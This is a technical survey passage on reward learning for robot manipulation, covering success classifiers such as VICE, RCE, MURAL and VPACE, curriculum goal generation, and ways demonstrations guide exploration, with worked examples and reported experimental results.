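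From camera images, the arm learned to push an object into place, put a book on a shelf and drape a cloth over an object. Each task took one to four hours of practice and 25 to 75 answers from the person. These times are short for a real robot, but the starting positions removed much of the search. The arm began each episode of the book and cloth tasks already holding the book or cloth, and the pushing task needed no grasp. As with the arm that started with a Lego block in its grip, the experiments tested whether a robot can learn where to put an object, but not whether it can learn to pick one up.

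Robotics researchers still train success classifiers for individual tasks, often only to detect success. *PAKT* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with teaching by moving the robot's arm by hand, uses a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and a computer memory module. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise. Failures that score just below this cut-off get no reward, but the robot also loses any guidance from lower scores, so its search depends on the teaching. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL, which lets a person intervene during practice, adds new examples to correct its classifier's errors.

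### Recursive classification of examples

VICE scores the current state, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then learns which actions lead to good states. Eysenbach and colleagues combined these two steps in *recursive classification of examples* (RCE). Its classifier C(s, a) takes a state and an action, and the odds C/(1 − C) estimate the probability that the robot will solve the task at a future step if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Nearer steps get more weight, as in contrastive reinforcement learning.

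The difficulty is that nobody has labelled which actions lead to success. RCE gets these labels from its own prediction one step later, using two kinds of training data:

- For a success example, paired with an action from the current policy, the target is 1 and the weight is 1 − γ.
- For a recorded move from s to s′, the program first computes the odds at the next step, w = C(s′, a′)/(1 − C(s′, a′)), where a′ is the action the policy would take there. The target is γw/(1 + γw) and the weight is 1 + γw.

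With γ = 0.99 and next-step odds of 0.5, the classifier's target is 0.495/1.495 ≈ 0.33, which corresponds to odds of 0.495, or 0.99 times the next-step odds. The estimate therefore spreads backwards from the success examples one step at a time, with the odds falling by 1% per step. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest C.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, for a table with one entry per state and action, this update matches value iteration with the reward (1 − γ)p(e = 1 | s). So RCE needs no separate reward network, but the reward it implicitly maximises is zero in any state that can't be a success. If none of the robot's recorded moves leads to a success, repeated updates multiply the odds by γ, driving them to zero for every action. A neural network may still give higher scores to states that resemble the examples, but the robot has no other guidance before its first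 success.

A subtler problem is that the examples alone don't determine how good each successful state is. Suppose 80% of a person's examples of a tidy room show objects on a high shelf and 20% show them on a low one. A small robot spends 20% of its time at the high shelf and 80% at the low one. RCE compares how common a state is among the examples with how common it is in the robot's data, which gives 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the high shelf and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the low one. The high shelf scores 16 times as much, although the person would accept either shelf and the robot can barely reach the high one.

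Collecting new data during training partly corrects this, because a successful state loses value as the robot visits it more often. In a simple navigation test with two groups of success states, an agent trained with RCE on fixed data went straight to the nearer group, while one that kept collecting data visited both. Eysenbach and colleagues also analysed a worst-case version of the problem that assumes nothing about how the person collected the examples, and showed that its solution is to match the distribution of success examples as closely as possible.

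### Hammering a nail

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated tasks with 200 success examples each. In five of them, a Sawyer arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift a puck, put a lid on a box or move an object from one bin to another. In the other two, a many-jointed hand had to open a door or pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The policies received positions instead of images. RCE did best on all seven tasks, and none of the other methods, including VICE, made any progress on the bin or hammer tasks. The scores were returns, such as how far the drawer had moved, so they don't measure how often the robot completed the task.

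The examples contained more information than just the outcome of the task. In the drawer examples the gripper touched the handle, and in the lifting, lid and bin examples the object was inside the gripper. A network that learned only from the gripper's position could therefore reward the robot for approaching the right object. The hammer examples came from the last 50 observations of recorded demonstrations, so someone had to demonstrate the task, and some of the examples may show the hand before it had finished. Episodes lasted 151 steps on the Sawyer tasks and 200 steps for the hand.

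Other experimental details also suggest that exploration is the limit. On the bin task, RCE worked much better when it used the larger of two classifiers' predictions instead of the smaller, which made its estimates more optimistic. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried starting the classifier with a prediction of success everywhere, to encourage the robot to try new things, but saw no improvement. From images, RCE learned to clear an object off a table and to reach for objects of sizes that appeared in none of the examples. RCE and every other method failed on image versions of the seven main tasks, which Eysenbach and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning values from images.

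The closest competitor was SQIL, a simpler method that gives a reward of 1 to the success examples and 0 to everything the robot does. It made progress only on the two easiest tasks. But the two methods also differed in how far ahead they looked when computing their targets. RCE used both one step and ten steps, while SQIL used only one. Adding the ten-step targets substantially improved RCE on two of the three tasks where Eysenbach and colleagues tested their effect, so they may account for some of its lead over SQIL.

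### Retests on harder tasks

A later comparison reversed the ranking, with SQIL almost always beating RCE. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested RCE, SQIL and DAC on 19 simulated tasks, including versions of the Sawyer and hand tasks and the harder stacking and insertion tasks from their work on guided play. The researchers had given all the methods slightly richer observations on the Sawyer tasks, but RCE did no better with its original code and settings.

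Ablett and colleagues also found that the original hammer environment can give high returns for unwanted behaviour. It lets a policy command absolute positions, which allows very coarse movements, and one of their own policies scored well by throwing the hammer. Another opened the door by hitting the handle without grasping it. A high score in the hammer environment is therefore weak evidence of skilled hammering, though these results don't prove that the RCE policy threw its hammer. The researchers built versions of these tasks that allow only small changes in position at each step.

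They attribute the poor results on hard tasks to success examples giving the robot as little information about how to reach the goal as a sparse reward does. A novelty bonus based on random network distillation did not improve SQIL, possibly because it drew the robot away from the task. The remedy from guided play, practising simpler tasks within the same episode, did help, though examples now defined the simpler tasks too. A person supplies some states in which the gripper has reached a block, and others in which it has grasped, lifted or released one.

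This wider practice created a new problem: the value estimates for unfamiliar states sometimes rose above those for success, even though no state can be worth more than success if success earns the highest reward. One policy tried to grasp both blocks at once, and another tried to almost insert the wrong block. Ablett and colleagues added a penalty for any estimate above the average value of the success examples, and called the combined method VPACE. RCE's targets can never exceed the target for success, so such overestimation can't explain RCE's weak results, which fits the view that exploration was the problem.

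VPACE consistently learned the simulated tasks, except for the original version of one in which the hand moves a ball to a target. No method earned any return on that version. When the true sparse reward replaced the examples, the robot never accomplished unstacking and restacking or insertion, even with the same schedule of practice. Adding complete demonstrations to the examples lowered the best performance, probably because the robot then earned as much for reaching a halfway state as for finishing. Eysenbach and colleagues had seen RCE fail with the same kind of data. So examples of the end of each stage can be more useful than complete demonstrations, if someone has chosen the stages well.

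On a real arm, VPACE learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL learned neither. Collecting the 50 examples for each main and auxiliary task took less than a minute in total. The search was small because the arm could only move along one or two axes and open or close its gripper, and it made five decisions per second. In simulation, Ablett and colleagues had found that slowing from 20 decisions per second to five greatly improved results.

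More recent work keeps RCE's idea of predicting eventual success but learns from whole attempts. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a model whose estimate rises as a robot nears success, falls when it makes a mistake and rises again if it recovers. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, criticise methods like VICE for asking only whether a state is a success, and not whether an action is likely to lead to one. They train a discriminator to tell successful episodes from failed ones and add its score to the sparse reward:

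r = (1 for success, otherwise 0) + λ log(w⁺/w⁻).

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the frequencies of a state-action pair in past successful and failed episodes, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The program caps the logarithm so that no single step dominates. The set of positive examples grows as the robot succeeds more often, whereas the original VICE keeps a fixed set.

Tsao and colleagues applied this to a large pretrained policy on four simulated tasks where it already succeeded 10 to 30% of the time. It reached 90% success in about half as many steps as with the sparse reward alone. On a real arm, success exceeded 80% on all three tasks, including two on which the sparse reward brought no improvement. But w⁺ has no data until an episode succeeds. On two simulated tasks where the policy began at 0%, they supplied 200 successful demonstrations, and their reward then did no better than GAIL.

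## Why success classifiers stop guiding the robot, and the 2021 repair

A person can supply examples of success before the robot has ever succeeded, so a classifier trained on them could in principle guide the robot's search for its first success. Whether it does depends on how it scores unfinished states. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) argued that ordinary training makes these scores either useless or misleading when a task needs much exploration, and they proposed another way to compute them.

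### A flat reward and a misleading one

Their example is a maze with an S-shaped corridor. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the success examples lie in the bottom right. It trains with VICE, so the states it has visited serve as the classifier's negative examples. Early on, those states cluster near the start, far from the success examples, and almost any boundary in between separates the two sets perfectly. A network trained until it stops improving draws a sharp boundary somewhere in the unexplored area and gives every visited state a success probability of almost 0. All the agent's attempts then score about the same, as they would under a sparse reward.

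In the simplest case, the classifier is a table with a separate entry for each state. If the robot has visited a state N times and the state appears G times among the success examples, the best-fitting probability of success is G/(N + G). When G = 0, this probability is 0 whether the robot has visited the state once or a thousand times, so it doesn't indicate how thoroughly the state has been explored. For a state with no data, the formula gives 0/0, so the training data don't determine the score.

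The logarithm in VICE's reward magnifies small differences in probability. Probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion give rewards that differ by 6.9. But training pushes both probabilities towards 0 without determining which should be higher, so the difference in reward may not guide the robot towards the goal.

The usual remedy is to make the classifier less certain. Weight decay penalises large network weights, and early stopping ends training before the network has fully separated the two sets. Both make the score rise gradually from the visited states to the success examples. In the maze, however, the network receives only the agent's x and y coordinates, so the score rises in a straight line through the walls. It is high just behind the last wall, where the agent is close to the goal but still has more corridor to travel. To continue, the agent would have to move away from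 the goal and receive lower rewards for a while. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) reports that the agent gets stuck there and never explores beyond the wall.

According to Li and colleagues, this often limits classifier rewards to tasks with "trivial exploration challenges". Robohub describes some of the earlier successes, including placing fabric, pushing mugs and manipulating beads and screws, as short tasks in which the robot finds the goal with little exploration. Singh and colleagues' book-shelving arm fits this description, since it began each episode holding the book.

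### Trying both labels

The proposed repair uses *conditional normalised maximum likelihood*, or CNML, a method of prediction that comes from information theory. An ordinary classifier fits its data once and then scores any state. CNML refits the classifier twice for every state it scores:

1. Build a training set from the success examples, labelled 1, and the visited states, labelled 0.
2. Add the state s to this set with the label 1 and refit the classifier. Record p₁, the probability it now gives to label 1 at s.
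3. Go back to the original set, add s with the label 0 and refit. Record p₀, the probability it now gives to label 0 at s.
4. Set the reward to r(s) = p₁/(p₁ + p₀).

Each refit measures how easily the classifier can fit a given label for s. If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the reward is about 1/2. If s lies among states the robot has visited many times, their 0 labels make it hard to fit a 1 there, so p₁ is small and the reward is close to 0. If s lies among the success examples, p₀ is small and the reward is close to 1.

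CNML is justified mathematically because it minimises the worst-case *regret*, which is how much worse its predictions score than those of a learner given the true labels but not the identity of the test point. An ordinary classifier risks a very large regret whenever it gives a probability near 0 to a state that is rare in its training data.

For the table with separate entries, Li and colleagues derive the reward exactly. Take a state that the robot has visited 8 times and that never appears among the success examples. Adding it once more with the label 1 makes one success in nine records, so p₁ = 1/9. Adding it with the label 0 makes nine failures in nine records, so p₀ = 1. The reward is (1/9)/(1/9 + 1) = 1/10. In general,

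p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1) and p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1),

and dividing p₁ by their sum gives

r(s) = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

| State | Visits N | Success examples G | Ordinary classifier | CNML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never visited | 0 | 0 | Undetermined | 1/2 |
| Visited once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Visited 8 times | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1/10 |
| Visited 98 times | 98 | 0 | 0 | 1/100 |
| Successful, not yet reached | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9/10 |
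| Successful, reached 8 times | 8 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every state's record before taking the ratio. This gives unvisited states a definite score and makes the score of visited states fall gradually. Where G = 0, the reward is 1/(N + 2), a count-based exploration bonus much like the 1/n novelty bonus.

The last row of the table means that once the robot has reached a successful state as many times as that state appears in the training set, the state scores no higher than one the robot has never seen. Some incentive to explore therefore remains even after the robot has learned the task. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage when the examples are incomplete. In their two-sided maze, the agent's five success examples were at the far left. Five other places on the right, nearer the start, gave a sparse reward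 but appeared in none of the examples. MURAL first headed left, then kept exploring in both directions and found the rewards on the right. VICE went only to the left and got stuck.

### What a network adds to a count

A pure count treats all unvisited states alike, so it would send the maze agent into a dead end as readily as towards the goal. A neural network doesn't store a separate entry for each state, so what it learns about one state affects its scores for similar ones. This lets the success examples influence the search.

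Suppose two states are both unvisited, but one resembles the success examples enough to count as if it had appeared among them twice. The formula then gives it 3/4, while the other gets 1/2. The preference also applies to familiar ground. After 8 visits each, the first state would score 3/12 = 1/4 and the second 1/10. (A real network doesn't add up fractions of examples like this, but the effect is of this kind.)

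The same arithmetic suggests why MURAL can get past the wall that stopped the smoothed classifier. The spot behind the wall resembles success, so its score may start at 3/4 and attract the agent. After three visits the score is 3/7 ≈ 0.43, below the 1/2 for an unvisited stretch of corridor. After 98 visits it is about 0.03. The rise in score towards the wall can still mislead the agent at first, but it shrinks with repeated visits.

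Li and colleagues tested both halves of this explanation. They removed generalisation by dividing the zigzag maze into a 16-by-16 grid and shuffling the coordinates, so that neighbouring cells no longer had similar coordinates. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, as a count bonus should, while VICE did not solve it. MURAL was more effective with the original coordinates. They removed the guidance by training the CNML classifier on visited states alone and adding its output to the reward of an ordinary success classifier. This version performed poorly, so combining novelty and success in one score works better than adding two separate scores.

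MURAL builds in optimism about unvisited states, which seems to have emerged on its own in Liu and colleagues' single-goal agent. Optimistic initial values had not helped RCE, possibly because training soon erases them, even for states the agent has never visited. CNML, by contrast, recalculates the uncertainty for each state it scores.

### Making two refits affordable

Refitting a network twice for every state is far too slow for reinforcement learning. Scoring one state in the maze took 15 seconds on the graphics card Li and colleagues used, compared with 0.0004 seconds for an ordinary classifier. Scoring the 1,000 steps in one round of training would have taken more than four hours, and Robohub estimates that training a single agent would have taken over a month.

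The refits are nearly identical, though, because their training sets differ by only one labelled point. *Meta-learning* makes use of this. The kind used here, model-agnostic meta-learning, looks for starting weights that one small correction can fit to any of many related datasets, whereas ordinary training fits weights to a single dataset. In each round, the program samples some visited states and makes two practice problems from each, one with the state labelled 1 and one with it labelled 0. It then adjusts the starting weights so that a single step of gradient descent, the standard method for improving a network's weights, solves these problems as well as possible.

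To score a new state, the program takes one such step with the label 1, returns to the starting weights, takes one step with the label 0, and normalises the two results as before. This now takes about 0.009 seconds per state. A complete training round takes 39 seconds in the maze, compared with 23.5 seconds for an ordinary classifier, and 39 to 74 seconds across all seven tasks. A robot making 20 decisions per second would need 50 seconds just to collect the data for a round.

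Two adjustments make the single step accurate enough. The new point is one among about 2,000, so if the program trained on batches of 32, only about one batch in 64 would contain it. The program therefore puts the point in every batch and reduces its weight to keep its total influence the same. It also gives more weight to training points near the state it is scoring, using the factor

exp(−2.3d/λ),

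where d is the straight-line distance between the two states. At a distance of λ the weight is a tenth, and at 2λ a hundredth. In the zigzag maze, which was 8 units wide, λ was 0.5. Someone has to choose this distance, and Li and colleagues tuned it separately for each task.

The approximation loses some accuracy, but the first step makes most of the possible correction, and further steps brought the scores closer to the exact values. The agent did much worse when the program took a single step from weights that had not been meta-trained, so the meta-learning was essential.

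With these shortcuts, the classifier's output tracks visit counts less closely. The classifier trains on a sample with equal numbers of success examples and visited states, not on the robot's whole history. N is therefore closer to the share of its experience that the robot spent in a state than to a running total of visits, and a state the robot visited a few times long ago may look new again.

### Seven simulated tasks

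Li and colleagues gave the classifier 150 success examples for each of seven tasks:

| Simulated task | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Zigzag maze, spiral maze | Position (2 numbers) |
| Arm pushing a puck to a fixed place | Hand and puck positions (5 numbers) |
| Arm opening a door to 45 degrees with a hook | Hand position and door angle (4 numbers) |
| Arm lifting a ball to a point above the table | Hand and ball positions, gripper opening (7 numbers) |
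| Four-legged "ant" crossing a maze | Body position and joints (15 numbers) |
| Many-jointed hand moving an object on a table | Object position only |

Each method ran with five random seeds. MURAL learned all seven tasks. It learned them more efficiently than VICE or a reward based on learned dynamical distances, and often reached a higher final success rate than most of the other methods.

The most informative comparison was VICE with a separate novelty bonus, because it had both of MURAL's ingredients. In the mazes, the bonus used exact visit counts, which a physical robot would not have. On the arm tasks, it used random network distillation. MURAL still did better, even though the researchers tried three strengths for each bonus. Adding a novelty bonus to SQIL did not improve it.

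MURAL also matched or beat a hand-written dense reward, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because that reward was only the straight-line distance to the goal, which is misleading in a maze. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the task well could probably write a better reward. MURAL has not been compared with a reward that has a term for each stage, like the Lego arm's.

Plots of the agents' positions showed that VICE's visits were concentrated near the misleading spot in the maze, while MURAL had moved on. MURAL learned the task after covering only about 70% of the maze, favouring places that brought it closer to the success examples. In the ball task, its reward rose smoothly towards the target height before the arm had ever lifted the ball that far, whereas the ordinary classifier's reward changed abruptly.

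Average distance to the goal can be a misleading measure of progress. In Li and colleagues' plots, several of the competing methods seemed to improve by this measure, but their success rates showed that they were often stuck. The original VICE experiments reported average distances, so they can't show how often the robot finished the task.

### Where nearness misleads

All of these results come from simulation, and Li and colleagues left physical robots to future work. Every classifier received a short list of exact positions and angles, which a robot with a camera would first have to extract from its images. That is a bigger obstacle to using physical robots than computing time, at least with small networks.

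Raw images would make both parts of the score less reliable. A change in lighting might make a familiar scene look unvisited and raise its reward towards 1/2, much as static attracts an agent that seeks novelty. An image of a gripper around a handle may also differ by only a few pixels from one of a gripper just beside it, even though only the first shows a grasp. MURAL's guidance helps only if states that the network treats as similar are also just a few actions apart.

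Where resemblance doesn't help, the robot has to count visits to each cell, which quickly becomes impractical. The shuffled maze had 256 cells. In the ball task, dividing each of the seven numbers into ten intervals would give ten million cells, and at 20 steps per second an arm would need almost six days to visit each one once. Many of those cells are physically impossible, but the robot isn't told which. Any realistic arm therefore has to rely mostly on the network's measure of resemblance.

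The arm and hand tasks differ in how much exploration they need. The door task needed no grasp, because the arm already had a hook attached to it. The ball task was harder because the arm had to find and grip a ball at a random place on the table. But a ball can't stay in the air by itself, so the success examples presumably showed the gripper closed around it, and moving the gripper towards the ball would already have looked more like success. In the hand task, however, the classifier received only the object's position, so every movement that missed the object got the same score. The robot first has to touch the object by accident, as with hindsight relabelling.

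The MURAL theorem also doesn't establish whether the policy that maximises the reward completes the task. MURAL's bonus for being in rarely visited states is not potential-based, so it may change which policy is best. Tsao and colleagues proved a stronger result for their reward, which compares past successes with past failures. If the same action in the same state always has the same outcome, any policy that maximises their reward also maximises the original sparse one. This guarantee relies on a true success signal, which MURAL doesn't have.

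### From rewards to intermediate goals

*Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) introduces OUTPACE, the most direct successor to MURAL. OUTPACE uses CNML to choose the robot's next practice goal, and a different signal to reward the robot for reaching it. The goals form a *curriculum*, a sequence that gets harder as the robot improves. OUTPACE picks them from states the robot has already reached, so each one is known to be possible.

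OUTPACE first measures how uncertain the classifier is about a state:

uncertainty = 1 − |p(success) − p(failure)|.

A CNML score of 0.5 gives an uncertainty of 1, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.2. Before the robot has found any success, the method favours uncertain states at the edge of the explored area as practice goals. As the robot finds states that resemble the success examples, the method shifts the goals towards them.

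Cho and colleagues found that their fast approximation of CNML sometimes wrongly marked states as uncertain when they were near the starting point or at the boundaries of areas the robot had already explored. A robot that followed those scores would practise returning to its starting point. They trained a second network to estimate how many steps a state lies from the start, and preferred goals that were both uncertain and many steps away. This network also supplies a dense reward for reaching each goal. When they used only one of the two criteria, the goals stopped advancing towards the success examples.

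The researchers tested OUTPACE on three point mazes, an ant task and two tasks in which a simulated Sawyer arm pushed or placed a peg. It was the only one of eight methods whose practice goals moved steadily towards the target on all six tasks. Its reward may explain part of this advantage, since six of the other seven methods trained with a sparse reward, and OUTPACE did worse when the researchers gave it one. Scoring states was also slow, because each one still needed gradient steps.

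Later that year, *Diversify & Conquer* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced CNML with a measure of uncertainty that takes less computation. The method, D2C, trains a network with two outputs. Both must give 0 for visited states and 1 for success examples. On points drawn at random from the whole state space, training also makes the two outputs statistically independent, so they tend to disagree where the data don't determine the answer. If one output is 0 and the other is 1, their average is 0.5, the same score CNML gives an unfamiliar state. The program gets this average from a single pass through the network, with no refitting, and uses it both to choose goals and as the reward.

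D2C also fixed a problem with success examples that lie in several directions. Once OUTPACE's agent had gone far in one direction, its practice goals became concentrated on that side and it neglected the rest. D2C instead had its classifier consider each success example separately and matched each one with its own practice goal. On six simulated tasks with several targets, D2C was the only method that reached them consistently and quickly. Removing the curriculum hurt performance most in tasks with complicated layouts, while removing the learned reward did the most harm in tasks that required complicated movements.

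The calculation that needs less computing requires someone to specify the limits of the state space so that the program can draw random points from it. This is easy for positions on a table but much harder for images, because random pixels don't look like anything a camera would record. Cho and colleagues name images as the main limitation of their method, because it adds small random changes to each goal. Neither of their studies included a comparison with MURAL, so the experiments don't show how much the curriculum adds to MURAL's original reward.

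### Removing the classifier

Ablett and colleagues' method, VPACE, adds easier practice tasks and uses SQIL's fixed rewards of 1 and 0 instead of a success classifier. They argue that a learned classifier can create deceptive rewards, and that having only final states to learn from makes this worse. The fixed reward is as sparse as possible, so the robot explores by practicing the easier tasks.

VPACE needs its value penalty because value estimates for unfamiliar states can rise too high, whereas an ordinary classifier scores such states too low. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays in a successful state forever collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so no state can be worth more than that. The penalty is proportional to the square of any excess over 100. For an estimate of 120, that square is 20² = 400. Without the penalty, performance on the simulated block tasks got worse as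 training continued, and two standard ways of restraining value estimates produced no successes in the test that compared them. MURAL limits the reward for each step to between 0 and 1, but that doesn't prevent errors in the estimated sum of rewards.

VPACE also needed few examples. With 10 per task instead of 200, it did much worse at inserting a block but stayed far ahead of the other methods at unstacking and restacking. It does need a person who can name the useful stages, which is the kind of help MURAL was meant to avoid.

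VPACE also ran on a physical arm, whereas MURAL, OUTPACE and D2C reported results only from simulation. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, describes classifiers whose developers deal with errors mainly by collecting better data. RoboReward, for instance, learns from robot video that includes examples of partial progress. In their experiments on a physical arm, Tsao and colleagues had a person mark each success and began with a policy trained on more than 60,000 recorded robot runs, so most of the search was over before they used the learned reward.

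## Using demonstrations to guide the search as well as the reward

A full demonstration shows both what success looks like and which states lead to it. IRL and adversarial imitation use the demonstration only to infer a reward. The robot then starts each attempt from its usual position and has to find high-reward behaviour by trial and error, even though the demonstration contains a complete example of it.

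### Stacking up to six blocks

Nair and colleagues measured what the route is worth by leaving reward learning out. Their simulated arm received the true reward, so the demonstrations could only help it search. They recorded 100 demonstrations of building a six-block tower in virtual reality, and used them in three ways:

- They kept the demonstrations in a second replay buffer. Each training batch contained 1,024 of the robot's own steps and 128 demonstrated ones, so the value estimates drew on successful stacking from the start.
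- They added an imitation loss, which is the squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's in each demonstrated state. A filter switched this loss off wherever Q rated the policy's own action higher, so the robot could improve on the recording.
- In some runs, they also used *expert resets*, which start a practice episode from a state taken from a demonstration. The goal was then the arrangement of blocks at the end of that demonstration.

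The bottom block starts in place, so a tower of two blocks needs one grasp and a tower of six needs five. The robot gets the sparse reward only when the tower is finished, while the step reward rises each time a block reaches its position.

| Tower and reward | Replay and imitation loss | The same with expert resets | Cloning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% |
| 3 blocks, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% |
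| 4 blocks, sparse | 1% | 54% | not reported |
| 4 blocks, step | 91% | 73% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, step | 49% | 50% | not reported |
| 6 blocks, step | 4% | 32% | not reported |

These success rates are medians over very few training runs. Each method was run five times with three blocks, twice with four, twice with five, and only once with six.

Pretraining a policy by cloning and then switching to reinforcement learning did no better than cloning alone. The pretrained policy could already stack, but the value estimates were untrained, so the first updates destroyed what it had learned. Keeping the imitation loss throughout training prevented this. Without this loss, the arm took about twice as long to learn the three-block tower and never completed a taller one. On the four-block task, it added one block and then stopped, because another attempt might have knocked over blocks that were already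 earning reward. This is a local optimum, like hovering over the second block, but here the true reward created it.

Expert resets counter this caution by regularly exposing the arm to the higher rewards of a taller tower. For small towers, they made performance worse overall. Nair and colleagues suggest that resets make late states too common during training and inflate the value estimates, which does needless harm if the robot wasn't stuck.

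Even poor demonstrations sped up learning. In a task where the arm slides a puck to a distant target, only 7 of the 100 recordings succeeded, but the robot learned about twice as fast as with hindsight relabelling alone. With demonstrations, the arm also learned to lift a block into the air without starting any episodes from a recorded grasp. This took about a million steps, or roughly six hours at 50 steps per second.

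### An exponential search

Ignoring the demonstrated route can lead to even more searching when the robot also has to learn the reward, because each change to the reward may start a new search. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved how much searching this can require in the worst case.

Their example is a tree in which the robot picks one of |A| actions at each of T steps. Each of the |A|ᵀ possible paths ends at a different leaf, and the expert always takes the leftmost branch. Every candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. In each round, IRL selects a reward and uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that maximises it. The robot gets no signal until it reaches the rewarded leaf, so it may have to try every path. Swamy and colleagues conclude that on some tasks, standard IRL needs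 on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions to find a policy whose return falls short of the expert's by no more than half the best possible return. Over 20 steps, that is about a million interactions with two actions, as in the left-or-right task, and about a trillion with four.

The learned reward can also send the search in the wrong direction. In a version of the tree from *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), the reward is 1 at the expert's leaf and at some wrong leaf. The reward learner can put this false reward on any leaf, because it only has to score the expert above the robot's past attempts, which don't constrain the reward at leaves the robot hasn't reached. Once the robot finds the false reward, the next update can move that reward to another leaf.

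Methods such as GAIL change the policy only slightly in each round, but Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these methods still have to solve the hard search problem at least once. In their simulations, the reward kept shifting as the policy improved, which increased the amount of practice needed and made training unstable.

The lower bound results from how the demonstrations are used rather than from the difficulty of the task. On this tree, a robot that copied the expert's actions would learn the right path without any practice.

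### Learning the last step first

Swamy and colleagues avoid the exponential search by working backwards from the end of the demonstration. Their algorithm, moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP), learns a separate policy for each step, beginning with step T. For step t it does the following:

1. Put the robot in a state that the expert occupied at step t.
2. Let it take a random action, and then follow the policies already learned for the later steps.
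3. After many such trials, choose the policy for step t whose results are hardest to tell from the expert's under any candidate reward.

In the tree, the robot first starts one turn away from the expert's leaf, so choosing between the two branches at random reaches it half the time. Once the robot has learned that turn, it starts two turns away and has only one new turn to learn. Working back to the root this way divides a single search through a million paths into twenty easy problems.

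The number of interactions needed for each step is at most of the order

log(|Π||F|/δ) · T³|A|²/ε²,

where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. There are T steps, so the total grows with T⁴. This is a worst-case guarantee, and for short tasks it is worth little. With two actions and ε = 0.1, leaving out the logarithm and constant factors, the formula gives 64 million interactions for 20 steps, more than it would take to try every path. For 50 steps it gives 2.5 billion, while the number of paths has risen to about 10¹⁵.

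The drawback of this faster training is that errors can add up, because training that always begins on the expert's path doesn't teach the robot what to do after it has left that path. If the average training error per step is ε, the final policy's return can fall short of the expert's by up to εT². Swamy and colleagues use an example with a cliff to show that no better bound is possible. Suppose an episode lasts T = 100 steps, and the robot has a 10% chance of falling at the first step and losing 1 point per step from then on. If it makes no other mistakes, its average error is 0.1/100 = 0.001, but its expected loss is about 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, which equals 0.001 × 100².

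Behavioural cloning has the same worst case as MMDP and needs no practice, but MMDP takes the robot's own later mistakes into account. Suppose there are three parallel lanes, where the expert drives in the middle and only the bottom lane is bad. If the robot's policy for step 2 sometimes swerves downwards, cloning still keeps the robot in the middle at step 1, because the expert stayed there. MMDP learns step 2 before step 1, so its trials for step 1 include swerves into the bottom lane. The robot therefore learns to move up at step 1, so that a swerve only takes it back to the middle.

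### Mixing expert resets with ordinary starts

By contrast, standard IRL's search can take exponentially long, but its error grows only in proportion to T, because the robot practises from the real starting position and has to deal with its own mistakes. FILTER, the practical method that Swamy and colleagues propose, combines the two approaches to train a single policy. Each attempt begins with an expert reset with probability α, and from the normal start otherwise. FILTER's error is at most the smaller of the two bounds, each calculated from the training error on the corresponding kind of start. Swamy and colleagues could not prove much more, since doing well on a mixture of starts doesn't guarantee doing well on either kind.

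FILTER was tested on five simulated tasks with 25 demonstrations each. On the walking and running tasks, a random action sometimes replaced the policy's choice, because cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. In the other two tasks, a four-legged "ant" had to cross a large maze. FILTER did better than cloning and an improved version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. For walking and running, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1, while in the mazes it was best to start every attempt from an expert state. This agrees with the block-tower results, where resets helped only once the search became hard.

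However, Ren and colleagues, who include all four researchers behind FILTER, report that the strongest of the maze results also relied on training with the expert's recorded actions, which the original paper doesn't mention. When they ran FILTER without this training on the large maze, it scored zero. Starting in the right places was therefore not enough, and the robot also needed to learn from what the expert did there.

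### Robots that cannot start halfway

Expert resets have the same problem as Go-Explore, because a physical robot can't load a saved state. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to backflip, which nobody can place in the air mid-flip. With a stacking arm, somebody would have to rebuild part of the tower before each attempt.

A robot can learn to reset itself, as the hand that turned a valve did, but only to states it can already reach. The most useful expert resets use states from late in a demonstration, which the robot can't yet reach on its own.

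Replaying the expert's data requires no resets at all. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, filled half of every training batch with demonstrated steps, scored by the current learned reward. Nair and colleagues had done something similar with a fixed reward. Wu and Choudhury also changed how the algorithm estimates the value of the next state s′. Normally it uses the action ã that the current policy would take there, which may be a poor one. In a demonstration, the expert's next action a_E is on record, so they combined the two:

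V(s′) = α log(exp(Q(s′, a_E)/α) + exp(Q(s′, ã)/α)),

where α is now a constant that controls how strongly the formula favours the better action. If Q is 5 for the expert's action, 2 for the policy's and α = 1, then V is about 5.05. The estimate no longer has to wait for the policy to catch up with the expert.

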